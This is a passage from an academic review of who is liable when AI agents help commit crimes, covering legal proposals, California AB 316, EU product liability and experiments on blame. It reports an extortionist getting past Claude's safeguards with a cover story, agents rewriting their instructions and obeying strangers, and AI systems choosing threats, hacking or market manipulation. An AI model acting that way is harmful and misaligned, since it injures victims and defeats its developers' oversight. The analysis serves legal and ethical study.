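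Krook also analyses a user who wants the crime and a group of users who share an agent. Across these five situations, he assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in only one, for the user who wants the crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or on whether they were negligent, and in nine he finds none. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent, which nobody can currently prosecute. A gap also exists only if nobody is liable, so the developer's innocence does not create one when the user wants the crime.

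He also considers what happens when a criminal's agent commits a worse crime than the criminal wanted. Relying on a 1985 decision, he writes that the user would be liable for a crime of the same kind if the user had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence that an accomplice intended to help with the worse crime. An extortionist who tells an agent to do whatever works would still have trouble denying that he meant this to include crueller threats.

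*‘Hard AI Crime’* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) defines the difficult cases by four features. The system chooses its own means to a goal that people have given it, and nobody takes part in its decisions. Nobody behind it intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the crime requires a particular purpose, the system acts with that purpose. Their example is a trading program told only to maximise profit, which learns to mislead other traders by placing large orders that it plans to cancel. Placing and cancelling orders is legal in itself and becomes a crime only because of the plan to mislead.

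Nerantzi and Sartor think such a program can form intentions but, like an infant, cannot respond to moral reasons and so cannot be guilty. This creates the criminal law's version of the responsibility gap. The 2025 extortion campaign was not a hard AI crime, because a person wanted the money and chose extortion to get it.

### Recklessness and strict liability

To fill the gap, Krook proposes punishing people for recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as well as for intending crimes. Recklessness is hard to prove against a company if thousands of employees each worked on a small part of a product, so he borrows the idea from Australian law that a company's state of mind can be found in its systems and policies. A developer that released an agent with hardly any testing could then count as reckless, even if no single employee was.

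Strict liability goes further, because it does not require proof of intention or carelessness. Krook would apply it to users and hired workers for risks that are common knowledge. One of his models is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. He would also apply strict liability to developers for risks to society as a whole, such as an agent that helps someone make a biological weapon, and compares them to chemical manufacturers whose products get into waterways. He also considers making it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, but acknowledges that this could also apply to researchers who do so for good reasons.

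The recklessness proposal is easier to defend, since it punishes people for something they did wrong. Strict criminal liability could convict a user who chose a well-tested agent and supervised it sensibly. Nerantzi and Sartor object that such convictions violate the principle that only blameworthy people deserve criminal punishment. As Krook recognises, the comparison with animals doesn't avoid the problem of foresight either, because a user may have no reason to think an agent dangerous until it does harm. Strict liability is easier to justify when it only requires a company to pay compensation, since the company can insure itself and include the cost in its prices.

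### Blaming the AI in court

Blaming an AI system has so far not helped people much in court. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, and it had called the plan "very wise". The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but still gave Chail a nine-year sentence, to begin in a secure psychiatric hospital. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

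In civil cases, where a victim sues for compensation, the best-known attempt to blame an AI system was Air Canada's. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such defences, cites the case and reports no example of one succeeding.

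The California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) to rule out the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously, before a court could accept it. The bill, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. In such cases, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert ...". The law is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

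AB 316 prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, though it does not deny that AI systems act autonomously. It has no effect on criminal trials, and a person who sues must still prove the rest of the case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

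AB 316 bars a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI agent acted on its own, but the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ordinary liability rules to them. The bill therefore does little for the victim of an unforeseeable act.

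Developers can also blame the user. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. That November, the company argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use. AB 316 does not rule out this kind of argument, because the argument concerns a person's conduct. It is weaker when the developer expected that kind of misuse, since a manufacturer normally has to allow for predictable misuse of its product.

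### What software makers owe in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It counts software as a product and treats whoever develops it as a manufacturer, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so it does not apply to the version of Claude Code that the extortionist used in 2025.

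Even for newer products, the directive would help few victims of such a campaign. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

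Under the directive, a hospital could not recover a ransom, and victims could not claim for files that thieves only copied, because copying does not destroy or corrupt them. The company whose database JadePuffer's agent encrypted would also get nothing, because its records were kept for professional use. The women in the refuge example might have a claim if an agent's threat to reveal their addresses made them ill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. The directive does not cover these financial losses either.

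A claimant must show that the product did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the harm. The court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be a poor defence for a developer whose own tests had shown the model making threats.

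The directive also weakens the argument that the user broke the chain of causation. If a defect and another person's act together cause damage, that person's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court found a model defective because it lacked reasonable safeguards against extortion, the developer would have to compensate an injured victim in full, even though a criminal deliberately misused the model, a fact that might protect the developer in a criminal court.

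The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari thinks the existing AI Act is enough. The debate followed a break-in that summer by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development as well, which matters because an agent can do harm before its maker sells it.

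### Making the AI system itself liable

Some people propose holding the AI system itself liable, and their argument is strongest when there is nobody else to hold liable. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, a court could seize its money or order someone to shut it down, much as courts can already seize a ship.

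Criminal punishment is harder to justify. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* argues that there is a coherent case for punishing AI systems, partly by analogy with companies, which the law already punishes although they have no minds of their own. Punishment might deter others and express society's condemnation. But the paper concludes that the drawbacks and the radical legal changes would outweigh these benefits, and that modest changes to the laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better.

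Krook adds that, in practice, a user could get around a ban on one copy of a model by opening a new chat. A court could ban the whole model instead, but that would also take away copies other people were using for honest work.

Nerantzi and Sartor try to avoid the problem of guilt by using penalties to deter AI systems without blaming them. They would keep these penalties separate from criminal law, because deterring people purely through threats would fail to respect them as moral agents. Suppose their trading program assigns honest trading a value of 2 units, and market manipulation a value of 10 if undetected and 8 if detected. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected value of manipulation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the program chooses manipulation. With a penalty of 100 units for detected manipulation, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4,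 and the program trades honestly.

In this example, any penalty above 38 units would be enough, but the result depends heavily on detection. If the chance of detection drops to 5 per cent, even the penalty of 100 leaves manipulation worth 0.05 × (8 − 100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.9 units, so the program cheats again. The method also needs a system that adds up costs and benefits in this way. A trading program may fit that description, but a language model does not normally calculate an explicit score for each option when choosing its next step.

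Someone must also design the program to count the penalty as a reason against an action. Researchers on a Max Planck Institute project therefore conclude that the only candidates for punishment are people who fail to build this in or who delegate carelessly.

The main objection to holding an AI system liable is that it could protect the people who profit from the system. An AI system has only the money that people let it keep. A company could give its agent a small account, take the profits out each week and tell victims to sue the agent, as some owners hide behind a shell company with no assets. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to carry insurance and keeping its maker and user liable too. But if the maker and user can already pay, the agent's own liability adds little for the victim. It is more useful in Leibo and colleagues' example, where the owner is dead and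 the agent has its own money.

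## Responsibility when many people contribute

In a lawsuit over an AI agent, the choice is usually between holding the maker or the user responsible, but a crime committed through an agent often involves several other people too. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes a similar difficulty in government, which he calls the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson rejects both responses. He would ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, by acting or failing to act, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

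Helen Nissenbaum took the problem to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, with Nissenbaum as a co-author, updated all four for machine learning:

- *Many hands.* Different teams choose the data, train the model, test it and put it into use, and they often start from a model that another company trained.
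- *Bugs.* Developers treat errors as inevitable, so nobody answers for them. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy will get some patients wrong even when it works as promised.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* Once people have blamed the computer, they stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
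- *Ownership without liability.* Software companies own and sell their products but disclaim responsibility for harm in the terms that customers click to accept.

Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity is a good example of scapegoating. Comparing AI systems to bullets makes them sound more passive than they are, but the point about blame doesn't depend on that comparison. Cooper and colleagues accept that a system may make a choice, and deny only that it does so with the deliberate intention that moral agency requires.

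### Who contributes to an AI-run extortion

The neutral-tool view assumes one user and one tool. The table lists people who might contribute to an extortion that an AI agent carries out. It leaves out the model because, although the model may choose the threat, it could deserve blame only if it is a moral agent.

| Contributor | What they supply | What they probably know | What they could do to prevent it |
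|---|---|---|---|
| User | The goal and instructions | That this is extortion | Not start, or stop at any time |
| Model's developer | The model and its safeguards | That some users will attempt extortion, but seldom which ones | Train the model to refuse, watch for misuse, ban accounts |
| Maker of the agent software | The program that lets the model run commands | That criminals could misuse it | Limit what the agent can do without approval |
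| Hosting company | Servers for the attack or the stolen files | Little, until someone complains | Close the account after a complaint |
| Seller of stolen access | Passwords or another way into a network | That the buyer is planning a crime, if not which one | Not sell |

One party can appear in several rows, and some rows may be empty. Anthropic made both the model and the agent software used in the 2025 campaign. Claude itself searched for vulnerable networks, so the extortionist may not have needed to buy access. Sysdig never observed the model used in the JadePuffer attack, so it is hard even to say whose safeguards failed.

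The seller of stolen access shares the blame, like a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a knife for a stabbing, and would share it even if the user had done all the hacking by hand. The developer's position is newer. A company that makes hammers has no contact with them after selling them, whereas a developer that offers its model over the internet runs the model on computers it controls. The model's commands usually run elsewhere, but the developer can monitor what the model receives and writes, and can cut the user off. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of that control and is more like the hammer company, although it still decides what to release.

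An agent's behaviour can also have several sources. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty researchers tested a group of agents for two weeks. A developer had trained the model behind each agent, and the agent's owner had added written instructions and permissions. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions, and some obeyed people who were not their owners. If such an agent does something harmful, the relevant instruction may have come from the developer, the owner, a stranger or the agent itself in an earlier session.

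Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe a hypothetical case in which a careful toolmaker contributes to harm. The toolmaker builds an agent for testing networks and gives it the best safeguards available, but someone later replaces the agent's model with a more capable one that gets around the safeguards. The toolmaker is still part of the cause, but Happe and colleagues think it is hard to blame anyone for a failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, the toolmaker's excuse is now weak, because toolmakers should expect better models to replace the ones they tested.

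Both the seller and the developer might say that the extortionist would have gone elsewhere. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one supplier, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories by a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 kilograms will kill the fish. If both dump their waste at the same time, neither could have saved the fish by holding back, so neither is responsible under the paper's strict definition. This seems to be a fault in the definition, since each factory dumped enough to kill the fish on its own. Thompson's test avoids this result because it counts an act as a cause if the act would have been necessary for the harm had nothing else been enough to produce it.

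### Harmless acts that add up to harm

Luciano Floridi uses the term "distributed moral action" for a good or bad outcome of many interactions that are morally neutral in themselves. Suppose a refuge for women publishes photographs of a garden party, a mapping company publishes pictures of streets, and a programmer releases software that matches the two. Together, the images and software reveal the refuge's address, although each contributor had an innocent purpose.

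Floridi proposes "faultless responsibility" for such cases. Under this rule, everyone who causally contributed is by default fully responsible, whatever they intended, though a good reason can override this. He takes the idea partly from strict liability and partly from the training of neural networks, in which a program traces an error back through the network and adjusts the parts that contributed to it. People whose combined actions cause harm would likewise trace the harm back, correct what they do and see whether the result improves. If they all know the rule in advance, they have a reason to check how others will use their work.

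*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* argues that recognising that responsibility is distributed does not tell us how to distribute it. The paper's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after talking to people on Twitter. One analysis put most of the blame on the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it, and much less on the users who had talked to it. Floridi's rule makes all of them fully responsible by default, so it cannot settle how to divide the blame among them.

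The rule does not fit the extortion campaign well either. Floridi distinguishes distributed moral actions from harms in which some of the individual acts are already wrong, and demanding money with threats is wrong no matter how many people share the work. The tasks that the GTG-1002 operators gave Claude looked harmless only because the operators had hidden the plan. If the rule made both the extortionist and a hosting company that rented out a server in good faith "fully responsible", readers could no longer use the phrase to tell a criminal from a bystander.

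Faultless responsibility is more useful when applied to people who helped unknowingly, provided it means a duty to put things right and does not imply guilt. The hosting company owes it to the victims to take down the stolen files and preserve its records, and the developer owes it to them to find out how the extortionist got past its safeguards, even if neither did anything wrong.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

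Responsibility can also fall too heavily on one person. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

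A more recent case shows why it can be hard to tell whether the blame is unfair. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The driver was at fault, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but she was the only person convicted. The people who had decided to rely on a bored human as the last safeguard were not charged.

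The 2025 extortionist was not in a moral crumple zone, because he wanted the harm and could have stopped it. An office worker who has to approve hundreds of an agent's messages an hour might be in one. If one of those messages is a threat, the worker will be on record as having approved it, and the employer may point to that approval. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on a model's judgement may approve destructive actions. Thompson's question about ignorance and compulsion helps here. If the worker had no time to read the message and would have lost the job by slowing down, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace.

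Investigators can make the opposite mistake and blame no one. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals for the government's failure to prevent them. One of its chairs later explained that a list of names would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. Thompson thinks this political decision was understandable but had serious drawbacks.

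### A vote that nobody wanted

A group can also produce a result that all its members oppose. Suppose a company will release an AI agent only if it passes three tests, and a panel of three people votes on each test separately. The table gives their honest opinions.

| | Resists misuse by hackers? | Resists misuse by fraudsters? | Can staff monitor it? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
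| Mara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owen | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Priya | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

Each test passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the agent, even though all three panel members think it shouldn't. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that in cases like this no individual is responsible for the outcome. Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, helped cause the outcome, and had an option that was less likely to contribute to it. Mara could have voted no on all three tests. So there is a gap in responsibility, which they call a void, only if it would have been wrong for her to vote against her own opinion on two of them.

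In their own, simpler example of a void, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made meeting more likely by choosing the other place.

Braham and van Hees then ask whether any way of making decisions can avoid such voids without also fragmenting responsibility. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a committee is hiring an economist. Two of the candidates, Ben and Alice, are theorists, and the third, Charlie, is not. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring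 of a man but not for the hiring of a theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

Their theorem covers decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If a procedure for making such a decision never leaves a void and never fragments responsibility, it has a dictator, meaning one person who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do. The neutral-tool view puts the user in this position. If the user decides everything and the tool adds nothing, the user is responsible for every feature of the result. Once other people's choices matter, no procedure can guarantee that there will be neither voids nor fragmentation.

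The theorem is less alarming than it may sound. Braham and van Hees count almost any set of possible outcomes as a feature for which someone should be responsible, including some that nobody cares about. They also leave out the possibility that a group could be responsible. And they prove only that each procedure without a dictator can go wrong in some circumstances. Jiang and Naumov, who use a different definition of responsibility, found many procedures without a dictator in which exactly one person is responsible whenever something goes wrong.

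Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmented responsibility than responsibility voids, and for an extortion this is clearly the better choice. The seller is responsible for the break-in, the extortionist for the threat, and a careless developer for making both easier. We would want a court to treat these as different wrongs.

Even when nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may still be responsible for allowing that void. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference because the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair has failed, even though no reviewer has. A developer that releases an agent without putting anyone in charge of detecting misuse is in a similar position. Thompson would give named people the job of looking for flaws in how an organisation works and getting them corrected. He admits that this solution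 to the problem of many hands involves even more people, but at least everyone would know what their duties were.

### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a theorem about people and AI agents working together. They propose four conditions for assigning responsibility fairly:

1. Only those who helped cause an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
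2. Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one party has a share that is not trivial.
4. The shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score an AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1. The score is the product of how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Their theorem applies only when people and AI agents form a loop, each responding to the other. They argue that if every AI agent in the loop has an autonomy of at least *a*, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. With *n* participants, the shares of responsibility can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Above that threshold, which they call the accountability horizon, the four conditions cannot all be met.

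Suppose an extortionist and one agent form a loop, and the agent's autonomy is 0.8. Neither can bear more than 0.2 of the responsibility, so at least 0.6 belongs to nobody, even though the extortionist set the crime in motion. This is hard to believe, mainly because of the second condition. A man who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins it and fires at a stranger can foresee the death with a probability of only one in six. If the stranger dies, the man is not only one-sixth responsible. The probability of a harm affects whether the risk was reasonable, but it does not limit how much blame a person can bear.

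The limit on foresight is doubtful too. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little one participant can know about an AI agent's private reasoning. But an extortionist who can't predict which threat an agent will choose may still be almost certain that it will threaten someone.

Even below the horizon, the theorem may not give a sensible answer, because it allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. In a loop of one doctor and two AI agents with an autonomy of 0.6, the doctor's share can be at most 0.4. The rest must go to the software, which is the scapegoating Nissenbaum warned about. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they say this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

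### Does sharing blame reduce it?

Under the fourth condition, responsibility is a fixed total, so one person's larger share leaves less for everyone else. Compensation works roughly like this. If an extortion costs a charity $300,000, the charity should get $300,000 back, however many people were involved. But even for compensation, the law does not always limit each person's liability to a share. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite, a victim can claim the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, and the wrongdoers can then argue about how to divide the cost.

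The size of a harm does not fix the total amount of blame for it. Suppose a man who is about to rob a bank alone lets a friend join him at the last minute. His plan, motive and knowledge are the same as before, and he is no less guilty because his friend is now guilty too. Thompson notes that the total can also seem too small. After a disaster such as a large oil spill, the faults of all the individuals together may not seem to match the damage.

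Someone who makes a small contribution is often less to blame than someone who does everything, because they did less or knew less about the rest, not because other people absorbed part of the blame. One person's fault can also reduce another's by changing what the other knows or can do. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient is less to blame if a nurse miscounted the swabs and said they were all there. Similarly, a user who gives an agent access to a client's records is less to blame if the developer falsely claimed to have tested it for that purpose.

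A developer can bear more of the blame for extortion without the extortionist bearing any less. Suppose two extortionists give AI models the same instructions and do the same harm. One gets past a model's good safeguards with an elaborate cover story. The other uses a model whose developer hardly bothered with safeguards. The second developer is much more to blame than the first, but the second extortionist is no less to blame than the first.

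We might blame the user less if a model had proposed extortion to a confused or vulnerable person who had not thought of it, because the developer's failure might then have affected that person's judgement. The 2025 extortionist chose extortion himself and wrote a cover story for Claude, which suggests that he expected it to refuse if he told the truth. He therefore has little ground to complain that its safeguards were too weak to stop him.

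The extortionist's guilt doesn't clear the developer either. Anthropic's responsibility depends on whether its safeguards were reasonable given the misuse it could foresee, and on how quickly it acted on what it could see. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests separating the ways we hold people responsible, so that a weapon's designer might have to compensate victims while a commander loses a promotion. In an extortion case, a careless developer could have to pay damages and improve its safeguards, but that would be no reason to shorten the criminal's prison sentence.

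## Experiments on delegation and blame

Jurors and voters will blame an extortionist and a developer based on their impression of the case, regardless of what each deserves. Psychologists have begun to measure how people divide blame between a person and an AI system, and whether people behave worse when a machine can cheat for them.

### Who people blame when an AI hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the story they used, a popular AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Henry and the AI each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. Each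 rating had its own scale, so a participant could blame both fully or blame neither.

In the first study, 50 people read that Henry had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI a mean blame score of 78 and Henry 45. The second study varied how much Henry had decided, with more than 50 people reading each version:

- *Goal and means.* Henry, whom the story calls a malicious user, tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
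- *Goal only.* Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank.
- *Neither.* Henry tells the AI that he wants to raise funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank to get it.

When Henry chose both the goal and the means, participants gave him a blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When he chose only the goal, his score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. When he chose neither, the scores were almost the same, at 49 and 73. This is odd, because Henry did less when he only talked about his plans than when he told the AI to get money quickly and let it work out how.

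Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. When the AI told him to break into the bank, participants gave Henry 87 and the AI 57. When it told him only to make money and he thought of the hacking himself, they gave him 94 and the AI 26. An AI that obeyed an order to hack the bank got 47, well below Henry's 87 for doing the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to depart from instructions. That assumption is less safe than it used to be, since a model can also refuse.

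The fourth study added a careless developer. In the goal-and-means story, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the goal-only story, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Henry had gone shopping while it worked. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories. Henry's blame score hardly changed when he had ordered the hacking, but it fell to 36 when he had only asked for money, even though leaving the AI unsupervised gave participants an extra reason to blame him.

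The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. In the goal-only story, this cut Henry's blame from 50 in the second study to 28. Part of the drop may have come from leaving out his political campaign, which the second study's story mentioned. But the first study's story also left it out, and Henry's blame there was 45, so a large drop remains.

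The table gives the mean blame scores from the last four studies.

| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry sets goal and means | 87 | 47 | – |
| Henry sets goal only | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI sets goal and means | 49 | 73 | – |
| AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | – |
| AI tells Henry to make money; he chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | – |
| Careless developer; Henry sets goal and means | 88 | 49 | 78 |
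| Careless developer; Henry sets goal only | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Split AI; Henry sets goal and means | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | – |
| Split AI; Henry sets goal only | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | – |

### The story nobody read

None of these stories matches the 2025 extortion campaign, in which the user wanted a crime committed and left much of the method to the model. In the goal-and-means story, Henry wants a crime committed and specifies the method. In the goal-only story, his purpose is innocent and he leaves the method open. His blame falls from 87 to 50, but we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The word "malicious", which appears only in the goal-and-means story, makes it even harder to tell.

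The results do support a guess that participants would blame the extortionist heavily even if he never chose a threat, because he intends the harm. Henry scored between 87 and 93 whenever he ordered the AI to hack the bank, and neither a reckless developer nor a more detailed description of the AI reduced his score much. When others contribute, people seem to excuse the user only if he meant no harm. Carro and Lagnado report that when only one party intends the harm, participants blame that party.

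It is harder to guess how people would judge the model. The AI hacked the bank in both stories, and its score was 27 points higher when the hacking was its own idea. This suggests people would blame a model more for a threat it devised than for one the user dictated. But in the goal-only story the AI also turned a harmless request into a crime, and participants may have blamed it for that. The model in the extortion campaign, by contrast, was helping with a crime its user had already chosen.

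A better experiment would vary the two factors independently. Some participants would read that a user told an AI to extort money from a charity and let it choose the threat, and others that the user dictated the threat. Two more groups would read about a user with a lawful aim, who either let the AI choose the method or dictated it. Another version could say whether the user read the note before sending it, which matters a good deal in the real case.

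### When the AI cannot pay

Jurors may legally have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and they cannot assign any to an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to unintended harm, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About a third assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it.

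If the company should answer for its AI, it should take on the AI's share of the blame once participants can no longer blame the AI. In 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants instead moved at least part of that share to the user or the victim. Some of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 27 per cent of the verdicts, the user's or victim's share rose more than proportionally. One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the victim's share rose to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30. Under the common rule that reduces victims' compensation by their share of the fault, a victim who had lost $100,000 would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

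*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. Participants read about two-member teams that handled bank loans and made a harmful mistake, with nothing to show which member was at fault. In a study of 602 people, participants held a human team member more responsible when the colleague was an AI than when it was another human. In the more harmful case, the ratings were 66 and 51 out of 100, respectively. People also rated themselves as more responsible when they imagined working with an AI.

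This seems to conflict with the bank story, in which people mostly blamed the AI once it chose the means. The difference may come from how autonomous the AI seemed. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI team member as less free to decide for itself, which helped explain why they held the human more responsible. In the goal-only bank story, participants read explicitly that the AI decided to commit the crime. How much people blame an AI therefore depends partly on how it is described, which gives a company and a user on trial good reason to describe the same system differently.

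### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do rather than whom they blame. In their main task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to do it in one of three ways:

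- *By rules.* They told the program what to report for each possible roll.
- *By examples.* They trained the program on data that was honest, sometimes dishonest or always dishonest.
- *By a goal.* They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The figure was about 75 per cent for those who wrote rules, 50 per cent for those who chose examples and 15 per cent for those who set a goal. In a second study of 801 people, delegation was optional. About half chose to delegate, and they behaved in nearly the same way as those who delegated in the first study.

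The figure for the dial should be read with care, because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. People who chose a position at random would count as honest about 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual result. But random choices would also put only one in six of those who cheated at the "maximize profit" end. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, puts the share who cheated fully at between a third and a half. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

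Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Anyone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" can hardly avoid seeing themselves that way, while a person who turns a dial towards profit can claim to have only asked for a good result. In Morrow's terms, a vague instruction seems to reduce the penalty of conscience for a wrongful act.

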